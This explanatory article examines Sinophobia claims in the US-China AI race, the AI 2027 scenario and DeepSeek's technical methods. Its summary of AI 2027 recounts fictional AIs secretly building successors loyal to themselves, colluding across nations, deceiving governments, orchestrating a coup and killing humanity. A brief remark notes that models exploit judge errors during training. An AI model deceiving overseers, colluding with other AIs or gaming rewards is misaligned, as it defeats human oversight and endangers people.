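# Accusations of Sinophobia in accounts of the US-China AI race, and the record of Chinese AI

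## What the accusation says and how it can be tested

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from companies in the United States and China. American officials, executives and forecasters commonly describe the two countries as running a race, and the Chinese companies as followers that keep up by copying or stealing American work. Critics in both countries call this picture Sinophobic. Sinophobia means fear of, contempt for or hostility to China or Chinese people. It is different from criticism of a particular act or policy of the Chinese state, though much of the dispute is about the boundary between them.

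The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to President Donald Trump, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, the American company Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Kratsios called this stealing, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist". Shen (2026) collected the replies in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Fable had gone public only on 1 July and joked that his company must have trained a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence)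 in 15 days. This only partly answers the accusation, because the officials had spoken of American models in general and named Fable 5 as one of them. Shen also reported that several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless", complained that the officials had not backed them up, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

Other replies go beyond evidence and property to question the accuser's motive. In June, after Anthropic had brought a similar charge against the Chinese company Alibaba, Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI firm SenseTime, attributed it to "technological hegemony anxiety" in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). That is an accusation of self-interest, which a rival of any nationality could make. *How Chinese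 AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang 2026) goes further, reporting that Chinese AI researchers, who have closer contact with American colleagues than almost anyone else in China, are starting to conclude that only "anti-Chinese ideology" drives the American labs.

### What the word covers

Koohan Paik-Mander made the accusation in its broadest form in *As China and the U.S. race toward A.I. Armageddon* (2025), an essay for the website Resilience. She draws a single line from the Chinese Exclusion Act of the nineteenth century through today's trade sanctions to the AI race. An accusation this broad is nearly impossible to test, because any restrictive policy toward China counts as another symptom of Sinophobia. It becomes testable when divided into three charges that are usually made together.

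One claim is that Americans cast China as a menace by nature, whatever its government or companies do. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the American data company Palantir, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". The linguist Emily Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, made the charge against OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations and the press coverage of them. She wrote that they present China "and by extension, all Chinese people" as the enemy, and that they echo AI 2027, a scenario that pits its American characters against a fictitious Chinese company. Bender herself makes the step from China to all Chinese people, and she quotes no sentence in which OpenAI or a journalist does so. Her point that OpenAI can invoke this enemy whenever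 it lobbies against regulation is better supported. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (2026) gives further examples of such uses, including a group backed by technology figures that paid influencers to present China as a technological threat, whether or not the people paying believed it.

A different charge is that Americans think Chinese engineers can copy but not invent. The stereotype has a long history in fiction. In *Technologizing Orientalism*, Roh, Huang and Niu go back to Dr. Fu Manchu, a villain introduced by the British author Sax Rohmer in 1912, who is brilliant yet plots to strengthen China by kidnapping European engineers. An obvious modern text to compare is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on two possible futures. In it, the company wrote that Chinese labs had come close to American models only because of "their talent, their knack for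 exploiting loopholes" in American trade rules, and their distillation of American models. The paper is not a plain case of the stereotype, since it lists talent first and elsewhere calls it world-class and innovative. But Anthropic does assert that talent would not have been enough, which is a claim about chips and training data. The claim may be wrong, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its being right, but evidence can settle it.

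Another accusation is that officials and employers treat people of Chinese origin as suspects. The harm falls on individuals who may have no tie to the Chinese government, and testing the accusation requires different evidence, namely prosecutions, visa rules and hiring. Hostile language can also drive people away even when nobody suspects them. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic for Google DeepMind to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", in particular its description of China as an "adversarial nation". He added that he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with such a statement.

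### McInerney's "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), a peer-reviewed article in *Big Data & Society*, is the fullest scholarly version of the accusation. McInerney, who works on gender and technology, gathered her material in 2022 and 2023 as a fellow of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She set eight daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", skimmed the headlines, and saved the relevant articles in a database, focusing on American media. She then closely read the language of these articles, along with government reports, officials' speeches and a Senate bill. She treats race as a structure of power and feeling that makes some claims about China sound natural, and was not trying to establish that particular speakers are racists.

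McInerney finds the rhetoric racialised in two ways. In one, speakers turn a contest between states into a contest between civilisations. Samuel Huntington argued in his 1993 essay "The Clash of Civilizations" that such conflicts are about what people are, and that this "cannot be changed". McInerney finds the same idea in three later examples. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, called the rivalry a competition of values in its 2021 report. A journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" of Chinese citizens. In 2023, an Air Force general credited America's "moral compass" to its being a Judeo-Christian society. McInerney argues that if the rivals are opposed by nature, cooperation looks pointless and only one side can win.

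The other way draws on older stereotypes of Asians. "Yellow Peril" is a Western fear of invasion or domination from East Asia. McInerney distinguishes it by how it merges a country's government, economy and culture with its people, including emigrants and their descendants. Techno-Orientalism is the related habit of imagining Asia in terms of its technology, with both fascination and dread. It took shape during the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s. McInerney uses her own term, Yellow Techno-Peril, for the two combined and directed at China. She traces the consequences from the killing of Vincent Chin to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage. Chin was a Chinese American draftsman whose attackers in Detroit in 1982 blamed him for the loss of car-industry jobs to Japan. She also cites the Secure Campus Act, a failed 2021 bill that would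 have denied Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and engineering.

The Japanese parallel is the strongest part of the argument. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and a military ally, so dislike of authoritarian rule cannot explain that panic. The Secure Campus Act is also strong evidence, because its sponsors defined who it covered by nationality, regardless of conduct. Other examples are weaker. When the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", it was describing a rival state, and it might have written the same about any rival of that size. McInerney also doesn't count how many of the articles she studied use racialised language, or systematically compare them with coverage of, say, Russia. Her study shows that the language exists, including among people in powerful positions, but not how common it is. National security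 is a competing explanation. He and Heeks, reviewing writing on an "AI cold war", found that state actors and policy pundits had largely shaped that narrative by treating AI as a security matter. Critics in their review object to racialisation, but also to exaggerated threats and to the profit to technology firms and defence contractors.

### The reply from the record of the Chinese state

The best answer to the accusation is that people can object to the Chinese state's record without thinking ill of Chinese people. Anthropic describes how security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress ethnic minorities. In testimony to the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, Andrew Lohn (2026) described espionage through telecommunications networks and the use of the Thousand Talents programme to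 poach specialised knowledge. Someone who fears what a one-party state would do with much stronger AI can give reasons that would apply to any such state.

Zhang recalls trying to explain this position to a Chinese acquaintance at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. She told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and thinks AI may multiply national power, so he wants democracies to dominate the technology. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang thinks that Americans in the field readily believe Amodei is sincere, while Chinese observers, used to looking for a coordinated plot, tend to miss his conviction.

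McInerney would accept much of this reply. In an earlier essay for AI Now, *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, she wrote that she did not aim "to defend, in any way, the AI policies of the Chinese state", and cited the state's persecution of the Uyghurs. She asked how critics of those policies can avoid treating the state, people and civilisation as one thing. She later advised journalists and officials to explain Beijing's actions by political and economic incentives and racial ideologies rather than by inherent cultural difference. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak of AI Now call the dominant narratives about Chinese technology "often Sinophobic" and, in the same short text, insist on holding both Chinese and American actors to account.

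The serious disagreement is over what people can reasonably infer from the record. Hacking by a state agency is a reason to guard against that agency, but it is poor evidence of how a particular start-up trained a model and no evidence about a graduate student.

### Weights, distillation, compute and export controls

Most of the factual disputes depend on a few technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's help. To steal them, an intruder has to copy files from the maker's computers.

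Chinese labs have released many of their models with open weights, which anyone may download, run and retrain. The American company Perplexity, for example, once offered a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that had been further trained to remove its censorship. Anthropic objects to open-weight releases because anyone can also remove a model's safeguards against misuse.

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. This doesn't require breaking into the teacher's systems. In the textbook version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word, but an outside customer normally sees only the finished text and has to train on that. The student ends up with its own weights, and may pick up the teacher's way of solving problems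 without either developer seeing the other's code. AI companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. China is short of it. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, produces about 4% as much total computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

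American export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic credits the controls with keeping Chinese labs behind and wants them tightened. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that the controls may speed up China's development of its own high-end chips. The controls also make it harder to judge the ability of Chinese labs, since a shortage of chips would slow down a lab however good its engineers were.

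### Four questions for each case

Statements are easier to check than motives, which are hard to judge from outside, as Zhang's conversation in Seoul suggests. Most of the checking can be done with four questions.

The first test is whether the claim is accurate, because nobody can call a statement prejudiced with much confidence before finding out whether it is true. Accuracy does not decide the matter alone, since people can make false claims by honest mistake and can state true ones with contempt.

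One test is whether an account distinguishes between the Chinese state, Chinese companies and Chinese people. Anthropic wrote that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws by itself, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding sees "some validity" in this, because Chinese regulations require certain firms to report such flaws to the government, but he cites a study that found the rules unclear about which firms those are. Anthropic wrote as though the lab and the party were one, even though the law is unclear on this point. Yao similarly objects that a nation is more than its government, and that "adversarial nation" includes everyone in it.

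One test is whether the speaker holds American conduct to the same standard. DeepSeek-R1 will not discuss Tiananmen Square, but in January 2025 Povolny found that Google's Gemini would list Xi Jinping's human rights abuses and refuse similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu. Ding doubts that Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.5 billion over accusations that it had pirated books, is the right company to complain of others extracting its work. Such comparisons expose a double standard, but they don't excuse either country's conduct, and Whittaker and colleagues warn that arguments over which country's abuses are worse tend to end in "whataboutery".

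Another test is whether speakers revise their claims when the evidence changes. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's paper of May 2026 has it arriving by 2028, with the same short window for action and no explanation of why the date had moved. Changing a forecast is reasonable if the forecaster explains what changed. The test applies to critics too. Those who dismissed the charge against Kimi K3 in July 2026 for lack of evidence would have to reconsider if Kratsios produced some, and he would have to withdraw the charge if he could not.

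## The AI 2027 scenario and its Chinese lab

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month forecast, in the form of a story, of how AI might overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with four colleagues, including Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material to make it more engaging. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that millions of people have read it, including Vice President J. D. Vance. Nearly every event in it has a date, so it is easier to check than a speech or a policy paper.

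The story follows two fictional companies as they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, which far outdoes people at all of it. OpenBrain, the American leader, calls its models Agent-1 to Agent-5. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. DeepCent is the leading Chinese lab. The authors wrote that they invented it to avoid singling out one of several strong Chinese developers, and named DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as examples. They also insisted that they were predicting these events, not recommending them, and that they hoped none of them would happen.

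### What China does in the story

In AI 2027, China's leaders take little interest in AGI until the middle of 2026. By then the country has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled banned chips, older chips it bought legally, and its own chips, which are about three years behind the best. According to a note in the scenario, China's stock doubles in a year, from the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to 3 million. Smuggled chips account for 450,000 of the increase, or 30%, and Huawei's chips for 800,000.

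At this point in the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, roughly level with OpenBrain's American competitors, which are three to nine months behind. AI 2027 says DeepCent does "very impressive work with limited compute" and attributes its lag to a shortage of chips and a lack of government support.

The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), who has always distrusted software companies, then begins to nationalise AI research. At first the companies only have to share ideas. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide work between their data centres, and within a year the best researchers have joined a collective under DeepCent. The state also builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for the researchers, and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips.

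Meanwhile Chinese intelligence agencies, which have long been taking OpenBrain's research ideas, plan to steal an entire model. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-2, which it keeps secret. The only people who know what it can do are the company's inner circle, a few dozen American officials and "the legions of CCP spies who have infiltrated OpenBrain for years". In February the Chinese government steals Agent-2's weights with the help of an insider.

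The phrase about legions is the closest the scenario comes to treating Chinese people as suspects, and the note to that sentence doesn't support it. The note puts the number of spies at "several" in a group of 250, and adds that they are often acting under coercion, for example because they have families in China. This is kinder than the sentence it explains, but it also directs suspicion more specifically at colleagues with relatives in China. A few months later OpenBrain introduces security clearances, and sidelines or fires some of its foreign staff along with people who have the wrong politics or worry too much about safety. The one remaining spy is not a Chinese national. AI 2027 thus shows, in half a sentence, that screening by nationality can miss a spy.

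The American President responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has tightened its export controls and asked the Pentagon for plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Some officials in Beijing want to try another theft, while others want to move against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

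The story splits in two in October 2027. The public learns from a leaked memo that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. People are furious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the main argument for doing so is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

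In the "race" ending, the committee decides to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Chinese safety researchers convince the General Secretary that misalignment is a real danger, and he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. By 2028 the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, has also turned against its makers, and the two AIs make a deal. Each frightens its own government with stories about the other country's weapons. They then offer a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI will replace them both. In 2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

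In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds models that do what their makers want. It loses its lead by doing so, and the President has most of its American competitors' compute sold to it. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, and the party settles for a quick fix that fails. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow Chinese progress by 40%. The President's AI adviser lists a compromise with Beijing among the options, but the President prefers another, "We win, they lose". DeepCent-2 then betrays China to the American AI in return for resources in space. In 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides have planned for years. CCP rule ends, elections follow, and countries join a world government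 that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

### How Chinese readers took it

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examines nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the first few days after publication. The liveliest was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which drew 155,000 views and at least 36 answers. Many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. One found the scenario "full of anti-China sentiments" and asked why former OpenAI people should hate China when, by the commenter's figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants. Hu Yiming also criticised the anti-China framing, especially on semiconductor controls, but engaged with the technical argument. Others suspected the authors were trying to influence American policy. At least one commenter took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's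 earlier predictions had held up.

The thread shows that the story offended some of the Chinese readers who discussed it. It doesn't establish how common that reaction was, because the researchers did not count the comments on each side and the respondents were self-selected. Some of the answers were themselves hawkish and called for China to take Taiwan.

Most of the other coverage contained nothing a Chinese reader would object to. Within a day of publication, two mainstream outlets, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried a long article with a timeline that left out China. One video-maker skipped the scenario's 2030 protests. Another posted an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander but ended it before the part about the race with China. The most faithful of the short retellings was titled "A Science Fiction Article" and had 24 views after two weeks. But the scenario's website could be opened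 in China without special software. The researchers think that writers probably censored themselves, but they couldn't establish whether editors or officials were involved.

The cuts, whoever made them, went beyond the insults. The Paper's account omitted the Chinese spies, but it also omitted the fictional General Secretary's request for a pause and the American president's refusal. The blogger Liu Pangpang kept the mid-2026 entry, "China Wakes Up", and joked that the country had surely woken up ahead of schedule.

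### Whether safety and American victory coincide

American critics, including Emily Bender, also objected. The essayist SE Gyges made a more precise argument than Bender's in *agi probably not 2027* (2025) and the debate that followed. Gyges pointed out that in the scenario Chinese AI is always misaligned, and only American AI might be aligned. Making AI safe therefore becomes the same task as making sure that America wins, which is convenient for American companies that want government money and light regulation. Gyges did not accuse Kokotajlo of dishonesty, and acknowledged that he had refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, but suggested that his years at the company had shaped what he took for granted. Someone who was apparently one of the scenario's authors replied in the discussion that he disagreed with most of the critique.

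The race ending of AI 2027 contradicts Gyges. In it, the American AI is the first to turn on its makers, and it succeeds because American leaders are determined to beat China. The President ignores the warnings he gets, while the General Secretary listens to his safety researchers. Anyone who took this ending seriously would conclude that winning the race and surviving it are different goals. The United States is also an aggressor in the scenario, sabotaging China's data centres and drawing up plans to attack them.

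The slowdown ending supports Gyges much better. America solves the alignment problem, wins back the lead it gave up and ends up running the world. The short summary of *AI 2027* calls the misalignment of China's AI "the main obstacle" to this happy outcome. *AI 2027* explains DeepCent's failure partly by saying that a lab in second place can't risk stopping to check its work, which would apply to a lab of any nationality. But it also states, without evidence, that DeepCent has less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain had in August 2027. OpenBrain had only about ten alignment specialists with access to its secret models, so the assumed advantage isn't large, but it does favour the American side.

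A reader who defended AI 2027 described an ending that it leaves out, in which China slows down and aligns its AI while America races ahead and fails to align its own. The American AI then either destroys the world or sells it to the CCP. The scenario's logic allows this ending, which is a good defence of the logic but also a fair criticism of the choice of endings. AI 2027 says that it does not endorse many of the actions in either of its endings. Still, the slowdown ending is meant to be the hopeful one, and a Chinese reader has to find hope in a story where China's own AI betrays the country to a foreign power.

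AI 2027 mostly avoids confusing the Chinese state with Chinese companies or people. It distinguishes the party leadership from the intelligence agencies, and the hawks from the doves and the safety researchers. DeepCent does become an arm of the state, but AI 2027 predicts this as an event with a date and a cause, and does not assume that Chinese companies have been arms of the state all along. In the slowdown ending, Washington does something similar with OpenBrain.

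In a 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read the scenario, answered that he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not. Gyges took this as proof that the scenario had failed, because the most important reader it could have had came away thinking about the race. Another participant replied that Washington had seen every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was a remarkable success that a vice president hadn't dismissed a pause out of hand.

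Vance's one interview answer can't settle this, since nobody knows what he would have said without reading the scenario. But each of the scenario's two endings contains an answer to his question. In one, it is China that begs for a pause, and in the other, America slows down alone and still comes out ahead. Vance's answer reflected neither, which suggests that Gyges was wrong about much of the text but may have been right about how people in government would read it.

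### The authors' case for an American lead

Many early critics had the opposite complaint, that the authors underestimated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a reply from the authors' organisation, gives their reasoning in one word, "compute". They estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and they expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. (The 12% in the scenario is a little lower, but the argument is the same.)

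AI 2027 gives the US five times as much compute as China but a lead of only three to six months, because the lead depends on the compute of individual projects rather than countries. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The scenario assumes that China would pool two thirds of its chips in a single project, which would then have 10% of world compute, while the leading American company would grow to between 15 and 20%. The American advantage between the leading projects is then only 1.5 or 2 to 1. The merger of the Chinese labs is therefore a generous assumption about China, even though it reads like a sinister turn in the story, because DeepCent would have far less compute without it.

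Other commenters thought Chinese talent might make up for the lack of chips. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The authors answer that America recruits from the whole world, and that they aren't sure which country has the advantage. But even if China had two to four times as much talent, they argue, it would not be enough, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model of AI development, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every new worker as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster. They write that China's advantage "barely even registers" on this scale.

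This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the first few doublings count the most when returns diminish. If, as a simplification, research speed is proportional to the workforce raised to a fixed power *a*, then 1000^*a* = 25 gives an *a* of about 0.47. Doubling the workforce would then make research 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it 1.9 times. An American lead of 1.5 to 2 times in compute might not outweigh that. The effect of talent is probably somewhat smaller, since the thousandfold workforce in the model is also better than the one it joins, but it would hardly be negligible.

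The AI Futures Project has two better arguments. The first, made in the scenario itself, is that by late 2027 AIs do all the research on both sides, and the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips. AI 2027 concedes that brilliant people could once make up for a shortage of chips, and cites DeepSeek's V3 model as an example. The second argument is that good ideas spread between countries. "Everyone is constantly stealing everyone else's algorithmic advances," the AI Futures Project writes, and it includes American companies stealing from China and from each other. By stealing it mostly means reading published papers, questioning competitors' models and hiring their staff.

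This remark suggests that the authors believe copying goes in every direction, but the story shows it going in only one. Chinese spies take OpenBrain's secrets for years, while OpenBrain is never shown taking anything from DeepCent. The nearest thing is a note that mentions DeepSeek's R1, along with a model from Meta, as an example of a way to filter training data that OpenBrain might use.

The same essay lends some support to Gyges's complaint about the race. Its preferred outcome is for both countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for AI. But it also tells readers who care more about winning that enforcing export controls should be a higher priority than immigration or even national defence. It says the stakes could be "total American domination of the future vs. total Chinese domination". A government official could easily follow the advice on export controls without pursuing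 an agreement with China.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

On the timetable in *AI 2027*, China should have brought its leading labs together by now, but it has not visibly done so. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) lists MiniMax, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot as separate makers of increasingly popular models in spring 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 under its own name in July. This alone doesn't refute the forecast, because the companies in the scenario begin by sharing only ideas, which they might do in private. But by the end of 2026 they should also be sharing model weights, and more than 90% of China's new AI chips should be going to the national project. No public evidence suggests that either is happening. There also appears to be no central zone like the scenario's at Tianwan. Such a zone would be difficult to conceal, and *AI 2027* itself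 says that major data centres are hard to miss.

The failure of this forecast is a problem for the theory behind it. If the Chinese labs remain separate, each has only a fraction of the 10% of world compute that AI 2027 gave DeepCent, and should be further behind the US than DeepCent was. Yet Asia Society puts the gap at roughly two to three months. If that is right, AI 2027 overestimated how far the Chinese state would go and underestimated what Chinese companies could do without its help. Its authors could reply that ideas leak, as they had said, and that compute becomes decisive only once AIs do most of the research. AI 2027 dates the theft of Agent-2 to February 2027, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

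The authors have revised their dates more openly than their picture of China. In a July 2025 note, they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when AI would outperform the best human programmers. In another that November, they explained that 2027 had been only the most likely year for AGI, and that their medians when they published ranged from 2028 to 2035. These dates matter for the scenario's American victory because, in defending that outcome, the authors agreed that China "will be in a strong position" if AI takes off only in the 2030s. By then China may be making its own advanced chips, although they thought strict export controls could delay that. At least one author's median therefore fell in a period when, by their own account, America might not win.

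In July 2026 the group published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on what it thinks should happen instead. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development ought to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year, and the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the two countries ban runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Alexander's blog, explains how each side could check the other. Auditors would install monitoring equipment in data centres and track new chips from the factory, until the Americans could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites open to inspection. The plan is a recommendation, so it does not withdraw the forecast about DeepCent. But it does not require either government to trust the other, and American data centres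 would have to admit inspectors on the same terms as Chinese ones.

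## DeepSeek's models, methods and costs

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 and financed from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It releases its models with open weights and publishes long technical papers about them, so outsiders can see what it invented more easily than at most labs. Its work is therefore a good test of the stereotype that Chinese engineers can copy but not invent.

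DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. Both drew attention far outside the field because they came close to the best American models at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost.

### How V3 saves computing power

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, each layer of the model compares the current position with all the earlier ones. It uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. The computer stores these lists so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill much of a chip's memory.

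Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V3's predecessor, makes the stored lists much shorter. A standard model stores separate keys and values for each of its many "heads", which compare tokens in different ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how V3 instead multiplies a token's internal state by a matrix and stores the resulting short list. Two more matrices rebuild the keys and values for all the heads when the model needs them. The model learns all three matrices in training, and so learns which information it can discard. It also stores one small extra key that records the token's position. The method shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running such models on Chinese hardware. Google researchers had earlier saved memory by making heads share their keys and values.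 DeepSeek reports that its method performs about as well as uncompressed attention.

Latent attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run. The saving in training comes largely from V3's mixture of experts. An expert is a block of weights inside a layer. For each token, a small router scores 256 experts and selects the best eight, while shared experts process every token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights, or 5.5%, are used for each token, and the cost of training depends mostly on the number used. Google had built large models this way years before, notably GShard. DeepSeek cut the experts into smaller pieces, which allows more combinations, and added the shared experts to hold knowledge that is useful for every token.

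Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Engineers usually deal with this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse because it conflicts with the main goal of predicting text. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the number for experts that had too many tokens and raises it for those that had too few. The number affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their output counts. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

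V3 also does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits are more usual. This halves the memory each number takes up and the data that has to move between chips. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, which risks rounding errors, so DeepSeek mixed 8-bit arithmetic with more precise formats. Other researchers had worked on low-precision training for years, and DeepSeek cites them. It claims to be the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model.

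The last big saving came from working around slow connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections to comply with American export controls. Slow connections are a serious problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts are spread over many machines and tokens constantly travel between them. DeepSeek wrote software that moves the data while the chips are computing, which hides most of the delay.

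### Learning from several answers at once

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Each reward has to be compared with a baseline, because a correct answer to an easy question shows little. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, a second model supplies the baseline by predicting the reward. This second model is usually about as large as the first. Its predictions are also difficult to get right, because they are made from partial answers, and a model that reasons at length may change its answer partway through.

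GRPO does without the second model. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer's advantage would have been only about 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If all four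 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The full method also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier version.

In DeepSeekMath, GRPO raised the small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO may not train models better than PPO. When DeepSeek later compared them on the same kind of problem, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is that it needs less tuning and memory, which matters a lot to a company short of chips.

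### The R1-Zero experiment

Developers usually train a model on worked solutions, many of them written by people, before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that these examples might limit a model by tying it to human ways of solving problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature*, describes the results of leaving the examples out.

DeepSeek's researchers started from V3's base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained to answer questions. They gave it a short template with instructions to write out its reasoning and then its answer. They then trained it with GRPO alone, using one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. Software checked the mathematics against known answers and ran the computer programs against tests, but nobody graded the reasoning. The researchers decided against using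 another neural network as a judge because they had found that models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during long training runs.

The training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Its score rose to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each question. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, it improved from about 55% to 90%. Its answers became longer, and it started to check its own work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Part of the improvement came in a jump after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length.

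R1-Zero's ability to reason came partly from its base model, which was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in the training data included many answers by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose. The researchers think that reinforcement learning found and strengthened good solutions that the base model could already sometimes produce.

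The AIME score also has a weakness, since V3's training data may have included the questions. The contest took place early in 2024, and the data run to July of that year. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it admits that this would not catch a paraphrase. A better test is China's national high-school mathematics olympiad of 2024, which took place after the data ended. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while the ordinary version of V3 scored 43.2%, a result that is hard to explain by memorization.

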